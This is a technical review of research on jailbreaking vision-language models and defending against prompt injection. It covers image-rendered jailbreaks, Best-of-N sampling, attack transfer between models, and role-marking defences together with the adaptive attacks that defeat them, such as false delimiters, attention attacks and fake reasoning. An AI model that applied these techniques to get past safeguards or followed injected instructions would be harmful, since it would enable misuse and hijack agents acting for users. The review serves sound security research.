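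These models evidently have a compact mechanism for refusing harmful text, which words in a picture can also activate, but no equally compact mechanism for harmful scenes. This is consistent with the low success of prompts rendered as images on GPT-4o and Claude, though nobody outside the companies can inspect the internals of those models. Li and colleagues also didn't test the older VLMs on which FigStep worked well, so the explanation for the change over time remains an inference.

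### Restoring text the model can't read

Legibility had a strong effect in the comparison of text and images. Success rose steeply as letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels and then levelled off. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how closely a picture I matched its text p by feeding both to an embedding model, which represents text and pictures as vectors in a shared space. The distance is

d(p, I) = ‖ v_I/‖v_I‖ − v_p/‖v_p‖ ‖,

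where v_I and v_p are the two vectors. Across the twelve letter sizes, a smaller distance went with higher attack success, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the models. But distance did not predict which kind of attack would work. The GCG and GPTFuzz pictures were closer to their text than the TAP pictures were, yet did far worse on GPT-4o. Distance seems to capture whether a model can read the words better than whether it will obey them.

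Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested whether reducing the distance between a picture and its text would make an attack succeed. They took pictures of tiny, rotated or blurred text and changed each pixel by up to 32/255 to bring the picture closer to its text in four public embedding models. They didn't need access to the VLMs they were attacking. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the change.

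| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel letters | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 44 → 58 | 54 → 64 |
| Rotated by 90° | 0 → 16 | 0 → 22 | 78 → 72 | 40 → 54 |
| Heavy blur | 0 → 10 | 0 → 28 | 52 → 72 | 44 → 54 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0 → 8 | 0 → 14 | 86 → 74 | 76 → 64 |

With 6-pixel letters, GPT-4o initially failed to read 35 of the 50 prompts and refused 10. After the attack changed the input, GPT-4o failed to read only 10, but it refused 28 and complied with one. The attack made the words readable, but safety training then blocked most of the prompts. Claude's refusals of prompts in rotated text fell from 27 to 19, so better legibility may not be the whole explanation. On Mistral, the change sometimes backfired, perhaps because clearer words triggered more refusals.

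The experiment used only 50 prompts, chosen because they worked as text on GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded pictures. That choice set the starting rate for those two models at 0%, and ordinary variation in their replies could explain some of the gain. Still, blurring a picture offers poor protection if an attacker can make the model read it without making it look much clearer to a person.

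### Repeated attempts in text, pictures and speech

A low success rate on one attempt also offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly, with random changes, until the model complied or the attempts ran out. They scrambled and recapitalised letters in text, varied the font, colour and position of words in pictures, and altered the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken requests. The attack needs no gradients or other information about the model. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for pictures or speech.

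| Model | Text | Pictures of text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

Picture attacks were less effective than text attacks on every model tested with both, and Balakrishnan and colleagues later found the same for GPT-4o and Claude. Speech attacks were more effective than text attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so accepting audio gave attackers a better route into that model. However, the random changes differed between the three forms (the pictures, for instance, never contained scrambled words), so the results don't compare the encoders alone.

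The success rate grew predictably with the number of attempts N, roughly following −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the form of input. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would roughly halve −log(success rate). A 10% success rate would rise to about 32%, and then to about 56% after another tenfold increase. Hughes and colleagues could forecast the final rates to within about 5 percentage points on average using only the first 1,000 attempts.

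Much of the attack's success comes from chance. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The random changes still helped a great deal, since resending the unaltered request was much less effective.

In a 2026 successor, *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied the same repeated sampling to a deeper disguise. They rewrote each request as a code-completion task and sent it up to 100 times to text-only open models behind SAGE, a defence that asks the model to assess a request before answering it. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 22% with Qwen2.5-7B and 15% with Gemma-2-9B. Success rates never exceeded 4.7% for a single attempt with the code disguise or 3.0% for 100 attempts with scrambled letters. Under a stricter standard that counted only specific, usable answers, the three rates for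 repeated code attempts were 24%, 8% and 1%.

In another test on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but an attacker with 100 tries at each request succeeded on 12 of 100 requests. SAGE makes the model judge the request and answer it in one reply, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable judgement. The researchers recommend a separate, deterministic check but didn't measure how many harmless requests it would block.

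Normalising the input with NFKC, lower case and standard spacing left all the scrambled versions distinct, because it doesn't put letters back in order. A normaliser that blocks styled Unicode can therefore still leave an attacker with a hundred different inputs to try.

### Feeding all text to the model as images

Most of these systems accept images as well as text. A more radical proposal is to supply all input as images, including typed text. This idea gained attention in October 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reads pages of text as images.

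In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) wanted to reduce the computation needed to process long documents, and made no claim about security. Their encoder divides a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vectors, called vision tokens, from which a language model reconstructs the text. The transcription was about 97% correct when the page contained up to ten times as many text tokens as vision tokens, and about 60% correct at twenty times as many.

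The security argument came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. He suggested that language models might work better if all their inputs were images, even when the user types plain text (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek’s new model sees text differently, opening new possibilities for enterprise AI*). In his post, copied on the site Linguista, he wrote that tokenizers bring "security/jailbreak risk (e.g. continuation bytes)", where continuation bytes are the bytes after the first in a multi-byte character. He also objected that two characters that look identical can become completely different tokens.

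If a service renders users' text as images in a font that gives the Latin and Cyrillic "e" the same pixels, swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's input. If the font draws them slightly differently, rendering limits the attack but doesn't remove it. Rendering also prevents unusual token splits and incomplete characters, but so does a tokenizer-based service that accepts only valid text.

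The argument doesn't apply to jailbreaks written in clear prose, which worked about as well in pictures as in text on Qwen3-VL. Users who can submit their own images could also use pixel attacks. A service could prevent this by converting all text to images itself, but it would then have to refuse photographs and screenshots.

Reading text from images reliably is another problem. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests how much DeepSeek-OCR relies on guessing likely words, using images of normal English pages, pages in which 10% of the words had two letters swapped, and pages of random letters. The table shows average precision (%), which measures how much of the transcription is correct.

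| Vision tokens per page | Normal text | Letters swapped in 10% of words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 88.1 | 42.1 |
| 256 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 61.7 |

With few vision tokens, the model evidently uses its knowledge of English to fill gaps. It turned the misspelling "ayreadl" into "already", which helps if the writer meant "already", but it also turned a scrambled "repeated" into "expected". Other models that convert images directly to text showed the same dependence on language knowledge. PaddleOCR-v5, an older kind of system that separates recognising characters from interpreting language, still scored 89.5% on random letters.

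This tendency works like a learned typo corrector and shares a weakness with other encoders that merge inputs. It can remove an attacker's misspelling, but it can also replace a rare name, a password or a line of code with something more common. It might also garble optimised suffixes, which would be consistent with GCG's poor results on GPT-4o, though Liang and colleagues didn't test attacks. Using more vision tokens reduces the problem but also reduces the compression that motivated the design. Even then, transcription broke down completely on documents of roughly 8,000 to 10,500 text tokens.

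Direct attacks on DeepSeek-OCR have so far been inconclusive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who sees only the transcribed text. The attacker adds random noise to a page, subtracts the same noise from a second copy, and compares the two transcriptions to estimate which pixel changes do the most damage. In a pilot with pixel changes of up to 8/255, none of nine pages met the researchers' criterion for success, and attempts to make the model output chosen text also failed. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself.

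An attack counted as successful only if the attacked transcription shared almost nothing with the original, so a page with half its text wrong would have counted as a failure. The attacker could also make at most 181 queries per page, and file compression may have erased some of the small changes. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so a real attacker could compute gradients through the encoder instead of estimating them from transcriptions. Sun and colleagues didn't try this, so their pilot gives little reason to think the model would resist such an attack.

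## Whether attacks carry over between models with different representations

Attackers who lack a model's weights often rely on transfer. Altered photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others. In 2023, GCG suffixes built on open language models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 2024, however, two groups found that pictures that jailbreak one vision-language model almost never work on others.

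### Pictures that work on one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from a suite whose models differ in image encoder, language model or training data, so the researchers could see which shared parts helped an attack transfer. They searched for a single image that made a VLM likely to answer a set of harmful requests, then tested it on new requests and on other VLMs.

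Within 500 steps, the search succeeded against every VLM it targeted, but the pictures had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those that shared the target's image encoder or language model. Attacking eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and produced a picture that worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

Attack images transferred only between vision-language models (VLMs) that were near-copies of each other. In one test, four VLMs started from identical weights, and three of them trained on the first one's data plus some extra. An image optimized against the first raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. An image optimized against a VLM after one pass through its training data had almost no effect on the same VLM after three passes. No image transferred to a VLM that had the same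 starting weights but whose developers had first trained only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model. Optimizing an image against eight near-copies of a target together produced almost the maximum score on the target, except when the target was the VLM whose connecting layer was trained first.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) tests Chameleon, a family of Meta models with no connecting layer. A discrete tokenizer turns each image into 1,024 codes, which the model processes in the same sequence as text tokens, a design called early fusion. The tokenizer's rounding step blocks gradients, so the researchers trained small networks, called shortcuts, to approximate it. Attack images built on Chameleon-7B never worked on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, a VLM with a separate image encoder, the images raised the success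 rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one more request out of 80.

For one of the two shortcuts, this result is weak evidence about transfer. Pictures built through it succeeded on 70% of requests while the shortcut was in place but on none when Chameleon-7B used its real tokenizer, so they could hardly have worked on another model. Pictures built through the other shortcut kept a success rate of 47.5% with the real tokenizer, so their failure to transfer is more informative.

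### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, based their explanation on a short proof. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers inside the network and w holds the weights that turn them into a score. Here φ covers everything up to that point in the network, not only the encoder. For any invertible matrix Q, define a second network with φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw. The two networks compute the same function, because

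w̃·φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

An attacker who changes the data from x to x + δ causes exactly the same harm to both networks, since the same cancellation happens at x + δ. The result is different if the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers. The first network's score then shifts by wᵀδ, while the second network's score becomes

w̃·(φ̃(x) + δ) = f(x) + wᵀQδ.

The two shifts are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ. For example, suppose the first network's score is the first of its two internal numbers. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, so its score is the second number. Adding 0.5 to the first number in each network raises the first network's score by 0.5 and leaves the second network's score unchanged.

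If Q is a random rotation, we can calculate how much of the harm transfers. The most damaging change of a given size points along w, so the ratio of the second network's score shift to the first's is R = wᵀQw / ‖w‖², the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the attack shifts the two networks' scores in opposite directions. On average, |R| is about √(2/(πH)), which is 0.012 for H = 4,096, the width of many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probability that |R| reaches t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so at this width |R| exceeds 0.1 with a probability below 3 in a billion.

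The proof also shows that if a developer scrambled a model's internal coordinates without changing the function it computes, attacks on those internals would stop transferring, but every attack through the input would still work. One-to-one encodings have the same limitation.

### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different random starting values. Attacks that changed the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on those they were built on, or slightly less well. Attacks that changed the numbers inside a layer were just as effective on the classifiers they were built on but mostly failed on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks differed little there. Building these attacks on up to seven classifiers didn't help them carry over.

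Gupta and colleagues tested language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed in front of a request's token vectors. Soft prompts don't have to match any real token, so a user who can only type text can't submit them. The researchers optimised 80 such vectors against each of eight models and tried them on other models of the same width, where they rarely had any effect. This evidence is weaker than the classifier result, because the attack's success on the model it was optimised against varied greatly from run to run.

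Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies along the way. The internal vectors that two of these versions produced for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was less informative. It compares how two models arrange a set of texts relative to one another, and some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. The proof suggests that CKA is less informative because rotating a model's internal space leaves the score unchanged but can completely defeat an attack on the internal numbers. Such an attack transfers only if the two models' coordinates match.

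In the last tests, Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes against two of 16 VLMs at a time and tested them on the other 14, without any pictures. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix, and was generally higher when the models shared a language model. Text attacks can therefore transfer between VLMs, but not reliably.

The researchers also got image attacks to transfer by optimising the connecting layer's output vectors instead of the pixels. This suggests that pixel attacks fail to transfer because the connecting layers differ too much between VLMs, while the language models after them respond similarly. The earlier study's result with a separately trained connecting layer also supports this. But someone who can only upload a picture can't set those vectors directly, so the experiment doesn't give them a way to make attacks transfer.

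### Are pictures data?

The proof alone can't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because every VLM receives the same pixels and in the proof a change to the input transfers perfectly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also claim that text is the data for a VLM, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of the model's internal activity.

This explanation is plausible for models with a connecting layer, but it isn't the only one. The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which two different VLMs do not. They may describe ordinary photographs in the same way yet respond differently to an optimised pattern, so a pixel attack can fail to transfer even though it attacks the data. Chameleon is also hard to fit to the claim, because its pictures enter as tokens, like text. Gupta and colleagues suspect that its models represent pictures too differently, but they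 did not test early-fusion models, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

Two other explanations don't require pictures to be a special kind of input. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacker has too much freedom. A picture has many more possible versions than a short text suffix, so the search can find a pattern that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model, or of eight models attacked at once. If so, restricting the search should improve transfer.

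Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found that changing LLaVA-1.5's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make a successful attack picture stop working, so the picture would probably fail on a different model too. As the search continued, the pictures also relied more on fine detail that carries little meaning. The researchers modified the search to reduce both problems, but transfer to closed models remained poor. With up to 100 pictures per request, success rates across three sets of requests were 1 to 3% on GPT-5, 1 to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 to 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

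The attacks transferred much better to three open models that Lin and colleagues class as adapter-based than to Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, which they class as early-fusion. They attribute the difference to architecture. However, the last two models also attach a separate image encoder to a language model, so the reason may instead be stronger safety training.

### Image attacks that reach closed models

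*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that restricting the search helps attacks carry over. The attacker builds one picture using one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The search randomly moves, rotates and resizes the picture at each step and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers with the intended meaning instead of one exact wording. Without the restrictions on the picture, the search produced what looked like noise, which worked well on Qwen2-VL but poorly on other models. With them, shapes resembling letters appeared, and average success on AdvBench across four other open models rose from 30% to 58%.

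Some of that success came from text, because the attack also adds a fixed instruction about how the answer should begin. On the same four models, plain requests succeeded about 6% of the time, and the attack without its picture succeeded 25% of the time. The full attack succeeded 58% of the time, so the picture added roughly 33 percentage points. On three small or older closed models, average success rose from 20% with no attack to 32% with the full attack, but that comparison doesn't separate the picture's effect from the instruction's.

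*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports similar rates for pictures built on Qwen-VL, with pixel changes of up to 32/255. Average success was 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with between 6% and 12% for an earlier method. Success on Gemini ranged from 11% to 59% depending on the set of requests.

The strongest transfer comes from attacks with a different goal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene, such as a market. They built the attack using only three public CLIP encoders, without querying the target models. Their method brings the altered picture's representations in several late layers of each encoder closer to those of the target scene and its captions. It also randomly disables parts of the encoders and favours changes that work equally well on all three.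 With changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. At 8/255, it succeeded 47.7% of the time across six of them.

The table compares success rates in per cent on closed models from three companies. Brackets give the rate with no attack, where the study measured it.

| Company | Jailbreak built on LLaVA-1.5, up to 100 pictures | Jailbreak built on Qwen-VL | Jailbreak built on Qwen2-VL, with added instruction | False scene built on CLIP |
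|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 1–3 | GPT-4o: 17 | GPT-4.1-nano: 39 (26) | GPT-5.4: 77 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 1–5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 30 | Claude 3 Haiku: 16 (6) | Claude 4.6: 82 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 6–19 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 35 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 42 (28) | Gemini 3.1: 81 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the target models, requests and definitions of success differ. Still, the last column suggests that pictures aren't inherently tied to one model's representation. Models trained to recognise the same things probably share many of the visual patterns that indicate a market, so an attack that imitates those patterns can carry over between them. A jailbreak picture has to make a model comply with a request, and no ordinary visual pattern apart from written words means "comply". That may be why the restricted search drifted towards letter-like shapes.

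The quality of the attack also matters. With the same three encoders, two earlier methods averaged only 36% and 44% on the ten commercial models. Anyone who tested only those methods would have substantially overestimated how much protection the models' different representations provided.

An attack that makes a model misread an image can also defeat safety measures without a jailbreak. When Nie and colleagues asked models to judge whether pictures were unsafe, the attack lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help. In one test on GPT-5.5, more reasoning raised the false-scene attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

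### Text attacks across tokenizers

A suffix optimised on one model can still work on a model whose tokenizer splits it into different tokens, so the exact token sequence isn't always essential. In the Chameleon study, a text suffix optimised on Chameleon-7B raised success on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% to 41.3%, even though that version of LLaVA uses Llama 3's tokenizer rather than Chameleon's. The effect was erratic, since the best suffix came from optimising on ten requests, while one optimised on twenty did slightly worse than no attack.

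Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, made a much larger comparison. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which use different tokenizers. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and examined all 380 pairs of source and target models. To measure how similar two models were, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal space. Models that shared more neighbours counted as more similar.

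When two models were very similar, how well a prompt worked on one reliably predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similarity was sufficient but not necessary for attacks to transfer. The similarity measure, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation. This suits attacks on text, which according to the proof don't depend on a model's internal coordinates.

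However, similar models often come from the same family and share a tokenizer and much of their training. Angell and colleagues partly controlled for this by making models from different families more alike. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family on about 52,000 harmless requests, and added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In the clearest case, a Qwen student and a Gemma teacher, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new GCG suffixes.

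The student and teacher kept their different tokenizers throughout, so the improvement in transfer must have come from the learned layers. But greater similarity between the models may not fully explain it. The researchers counted only jailbreaks that worked well on the student, and the added refusals may have made the student harder to break. The jailbreaks that still worked would then have been stronger and might succeed on any model.

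These results show that changing the tokenizer often fails to stop a text attack, but they don't measure how much protection the change provides. Measuring that would require models that differ only in their tokenizers. All 20 models used subword tokens, so the study gives no evidence about transfer to models that take bytes or rendered text.

### Protection from outsiders only

When an attack fails to transfer, the target may still be just as vulnerable to someone who has its weights. Schaeffer and colleagues broke every VLM they attacked directly, including those that had resisted pictures built on other models. Poor transfer therefore offers almost no protection to an open model, because anyone can download its weights and use them to build a new picture.

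Reducing the white-box weakness means changing how the model responds. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. Although the training used only text and left the image tokenizer unchanged, it reduced the success rate of images optimised against the defended Chameleon-7B from about 70% to at most 3.8%. However, the defence often made the model produce gibberish, so some of this robustness came from making the model less useful.

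Poor transfer makes a closed model harder to attack, but how much harder depends on how closely an attacker can approximate it. A company that builds its product by lightly fine-tuning an open model gives attackers a near-copy to practise on, and near-copies were the one case in which image jailbreaks transferred from the start. Reusing a public image encoder creates a similar risk. Even when no similar public model exists, an attacker may be able to make a closer substitute by training an open model on the closed model's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with open models as the targets and needed only the targets' answers to harmless requests, which a service would have little reason to block.

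## Marking instructions and data inside the representation to stop prompt injection

A prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, which a model can read in any encoding, so replacing tokens with bytes or characters does nothing to stop it. The model may also need to read the sentence because the user asked for a summary of the email that contains it, but the model has no record of who wrote the sentence.

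The encoder computes φ(s) from the text s alone, so a sentence gets the same code whether the user typed it or a stranger sent it. The model has to infer the source from the surrounding text, which the attacker partly controls. A marked representation φ(s, r) also depends on a role r, such as "instruction" or "data". *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives the example of an email client, which receives the request from its user and the messages from the mailbox. Because the client sets r, an attacker who controls every word of an email still can't change the email's role.

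The mark alone doesn't stop the attack, because the code still contains the whole sentence and a learned model g could follow that sentence regardless of r. The protection depends on what g learns to do with the mark.

### Four kinds of mark

The simplest way to mark data is to put a pair of reserved tokens around it. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes two related defences that do this, StruQ and SecAlign. Each adds delimiter tokens to the vocabulary and filters them out of untrusted text, so text in an email can't end the data section and start a new instruction section. StruQ trains the model on examples with planted instructions, where the correct reply follows only the genuine instruction. SecAlign instead uses DPO to train the model to prefer a reply that follows the genuine instruction over one that follows the planted one.

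Delimiters mark only the two ends of a passage, and every token in between keeps its usual vector. ISE, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks each token by adding a learned offset to its vector. ASIDE instead applies a fixed 90° rotation to each data token's vector, splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The result is perpendicular to the vector the same token would have in an instruction. The rotation has no learned parameters, and it preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them, so the model can reuse much of what it learned in pretraining.

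The fourth kind of mark also acts inside the model. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token one of four labels: system prompt, the model's own output, user, or untrusted outside source. Each label adds a small learned vector to the token. It also changes attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. The score that determines how much token i draws on token j becomes

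a_ij = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where the first term depends on the content of the two tokens and B depends only on their labels. Training starts with a large negative B wherever the user's text or the model's own reply would draw on untrusted text. The model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a B of −5, for example, would divide an untrusted token's weight by about 150 relative to the others.

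The table shows what each method does to a token whose usual vector is (3, 1). The numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries.

| Mark | Token in the user's instruction | Same token in untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved delimiters | (3, 1) | (3, 1), between two delimiters |
| Learned offset (ISE) | (3, 1) | (3.5, 0.8) |
| Fixed rotation (ASIDE) | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Origin labels | (3, 1) plus a small "user" vector | (3, 1) plus a small "untrusted" vector, with reduced attention |

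### The rotation on fixed attacks

Zverev and colleagues trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared ASIDE and ISE with a version that used only delimiters and a written explanation to show which part was data. The BIPIA tests put attackers' instructions inside emails, web pages, tables or code. The StruQ tests insert a command to print a particular word, either after the data or both before and after it. The table shows average attack success in per cent. The ISE averages are calculated from its results on each model.

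| Test | Delimiters only | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, command after the data (StruQ-ID) | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, command before and after (StruQ-OOD) | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

The rotation's effect varied widely between models. On StruQ-ID, it reduced attack success from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest attack in that test, which adds the command with no disguise, became more successful on Llama 3.1, rising from 21.6% to 36.1%. On Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, but on one measure the share of legitimate instructions the model followed also fell, from 45.0% to 25.3%. Part of its apparent robustness may therefore come from following fewer instructions of any kind, although its score on a second measure of usefulness rose slightly.

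Zverev and colleagues isolated the effect of the mark using 1,000 examples with an instruction planted in the data. They gave the planted tokens their unrotated vectors and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. Since φ changed and g did not, the difference must come from the representation.

A further test suggests why the rotation works better than the offset. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. Half of the data sections contained instructions, so the classifiers couldn't rely on wording alone. With both ISE and ASIDE, they separated the two roles perfectly at the input. In later layers, accuracy with ISE fell to about the level of the delimiter-only model, while accuracy with ASIDE stayed the highest. But after several layers, the classifiers could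 also separate the roles fairly reliably in the delimiter-only model, which still obeyed many planted instructions, so a model can evidently represent where text came from without acting on it.

All the attacks in these tests, including those in the appendix, used fixed text or simple fixed recipes. The most sophisticated recipe adds a fake answer to the user's request and then imitates the start of a new instruction. Zverev and colleagues did not search for wording or token sequences that defeat the rotation. Their results therefore show that the rotation makes fewer known attacks succeed, but leave open how it would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

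### Delimiters under adaptive attack

StruQ and SecAlign once had similarly encouraging results, with handwritten injections succeeding close to 0% of the time. But their filter removes only the exact delimiter tokens. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found the ordinary tokens whose vectors lie closest to those of the delimiters and used them to mark a false instruction section. The attack resembles one that uses lookalike letters, but the substitutes have similar vectors rather than similar shapes.

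Jia and colleagues scored each defended Llama 3 model from 0 to 1 on how well it completed the attacker's task. With GCG, the false delimiters raised the score on SecAlign from 0.24 to 0.46 in one collection of tasks and from 0.72 to 0.88 in another. On StruQ, they raised it from 0.80 and 0.88 to 1.00 in both. The GCG tests used only 50 and 25 examples. With a handwritten attack on SecAlign, the false delimiters lowered the score slightly. The defences also reduced the model's average score on seven ordinary language tasks, from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

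Pandya and colleagues attacked the model's attention directly. A planted command would succeed easily if the model ignored everything else in its input, so their attack first searches for tokens that concentrate attention on the command. The search gives more weight to the parts of the attention mechanism that most affect the attacker's desired output. Ordinary GCG then continues from the tokens this search finds. The table shows both methods' success rates against SecAlign, in per cent, with the same number of search steps.

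| Optimised tokens | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, attention attack | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 35 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

With only 40 examples, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but the rise with more tokens is large. StruQ was weaker still. With 20 tokens, GCG broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 on Llama, and the attention attack broke another 10 on Mistral and 8 on Llama. Image attacks usually have a pixel limit that keeps the change hard to see, but a planted passage has no comparable limit because a web page can be almost any length. A defence that holds against 20 optimised tokens may therefore not hold against 35.

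These attacks need the model's weights, but Nasr and colleagues broke similar defences without them. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, without retraining. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting about 1% of the time. An adaptive attack, which used a language model to propose rewrites of the injection and kept the most promising ones, succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign intended for agents, from 2% to 96%. Attacks written by a language model trained for the task with reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested.

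Many of the attacks on StruQ imitated system messages. Others presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards completing the user's request. The second kind doesn't need to forge the mark. The agent may act on text labelled as data because data often should affect what an agent does. For example, if an email reports that a meeting has moved, an agent managing a calendar should use that information, but it can't determine from a source label whether the report is true.

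### Text that sounds like an instruction

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the speaker more by style than by tags. To measure this, they wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in the tags for different roles, such as user and tool, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's activations. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect.

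Next, they put real users' messages inside tags for tool output, the role in which an agent receives web pages. In four open models, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output. The messages' style had the same internal effect as a user tag and outweighed the actual tag.

This reading also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues placed one command, to upload a secret file, inside 212 framings and made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts in which the command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% of those in which it registered most strongly. Merely stating that the text came from the user often strengthened the reading. Some framings may be more persuasive for other reasons, but the relation held even among framings that claimed the same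 role.

A second attack gives stronger evidence that style matters. Ye and colleagues inserted fake reasoning in the style of the target model's own reasoning, which made six OpenAI models comply with harmful requests about 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the same reasoning in a different style, compliance fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

The role tags in these experiments surround a passage, much like StruQ's delimiters. A rotation or an origin label applies to every token, so style might not override it as easily as it overrides role tags. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to evaluate such defences, but leave this for future work.

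### Cutting untrusted text off

Of the four marks, origin labels have the best reported resistance to white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with GCG and with NeuExe, which learns trigger text that makes a model carry out a planted instruction. Each attack ran for 2,000 steps. The middle column shows results for a model given the same attack-resistance training without the labels. Figures are attack success rates in per cent.

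| Attack | No defence | Training only | Training and origin labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| NeuExe | 48.4 | 19.7 | 1.6 |

(Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues give NeuExe rates of 47.8% with no defence and 0.9% with the labels.)

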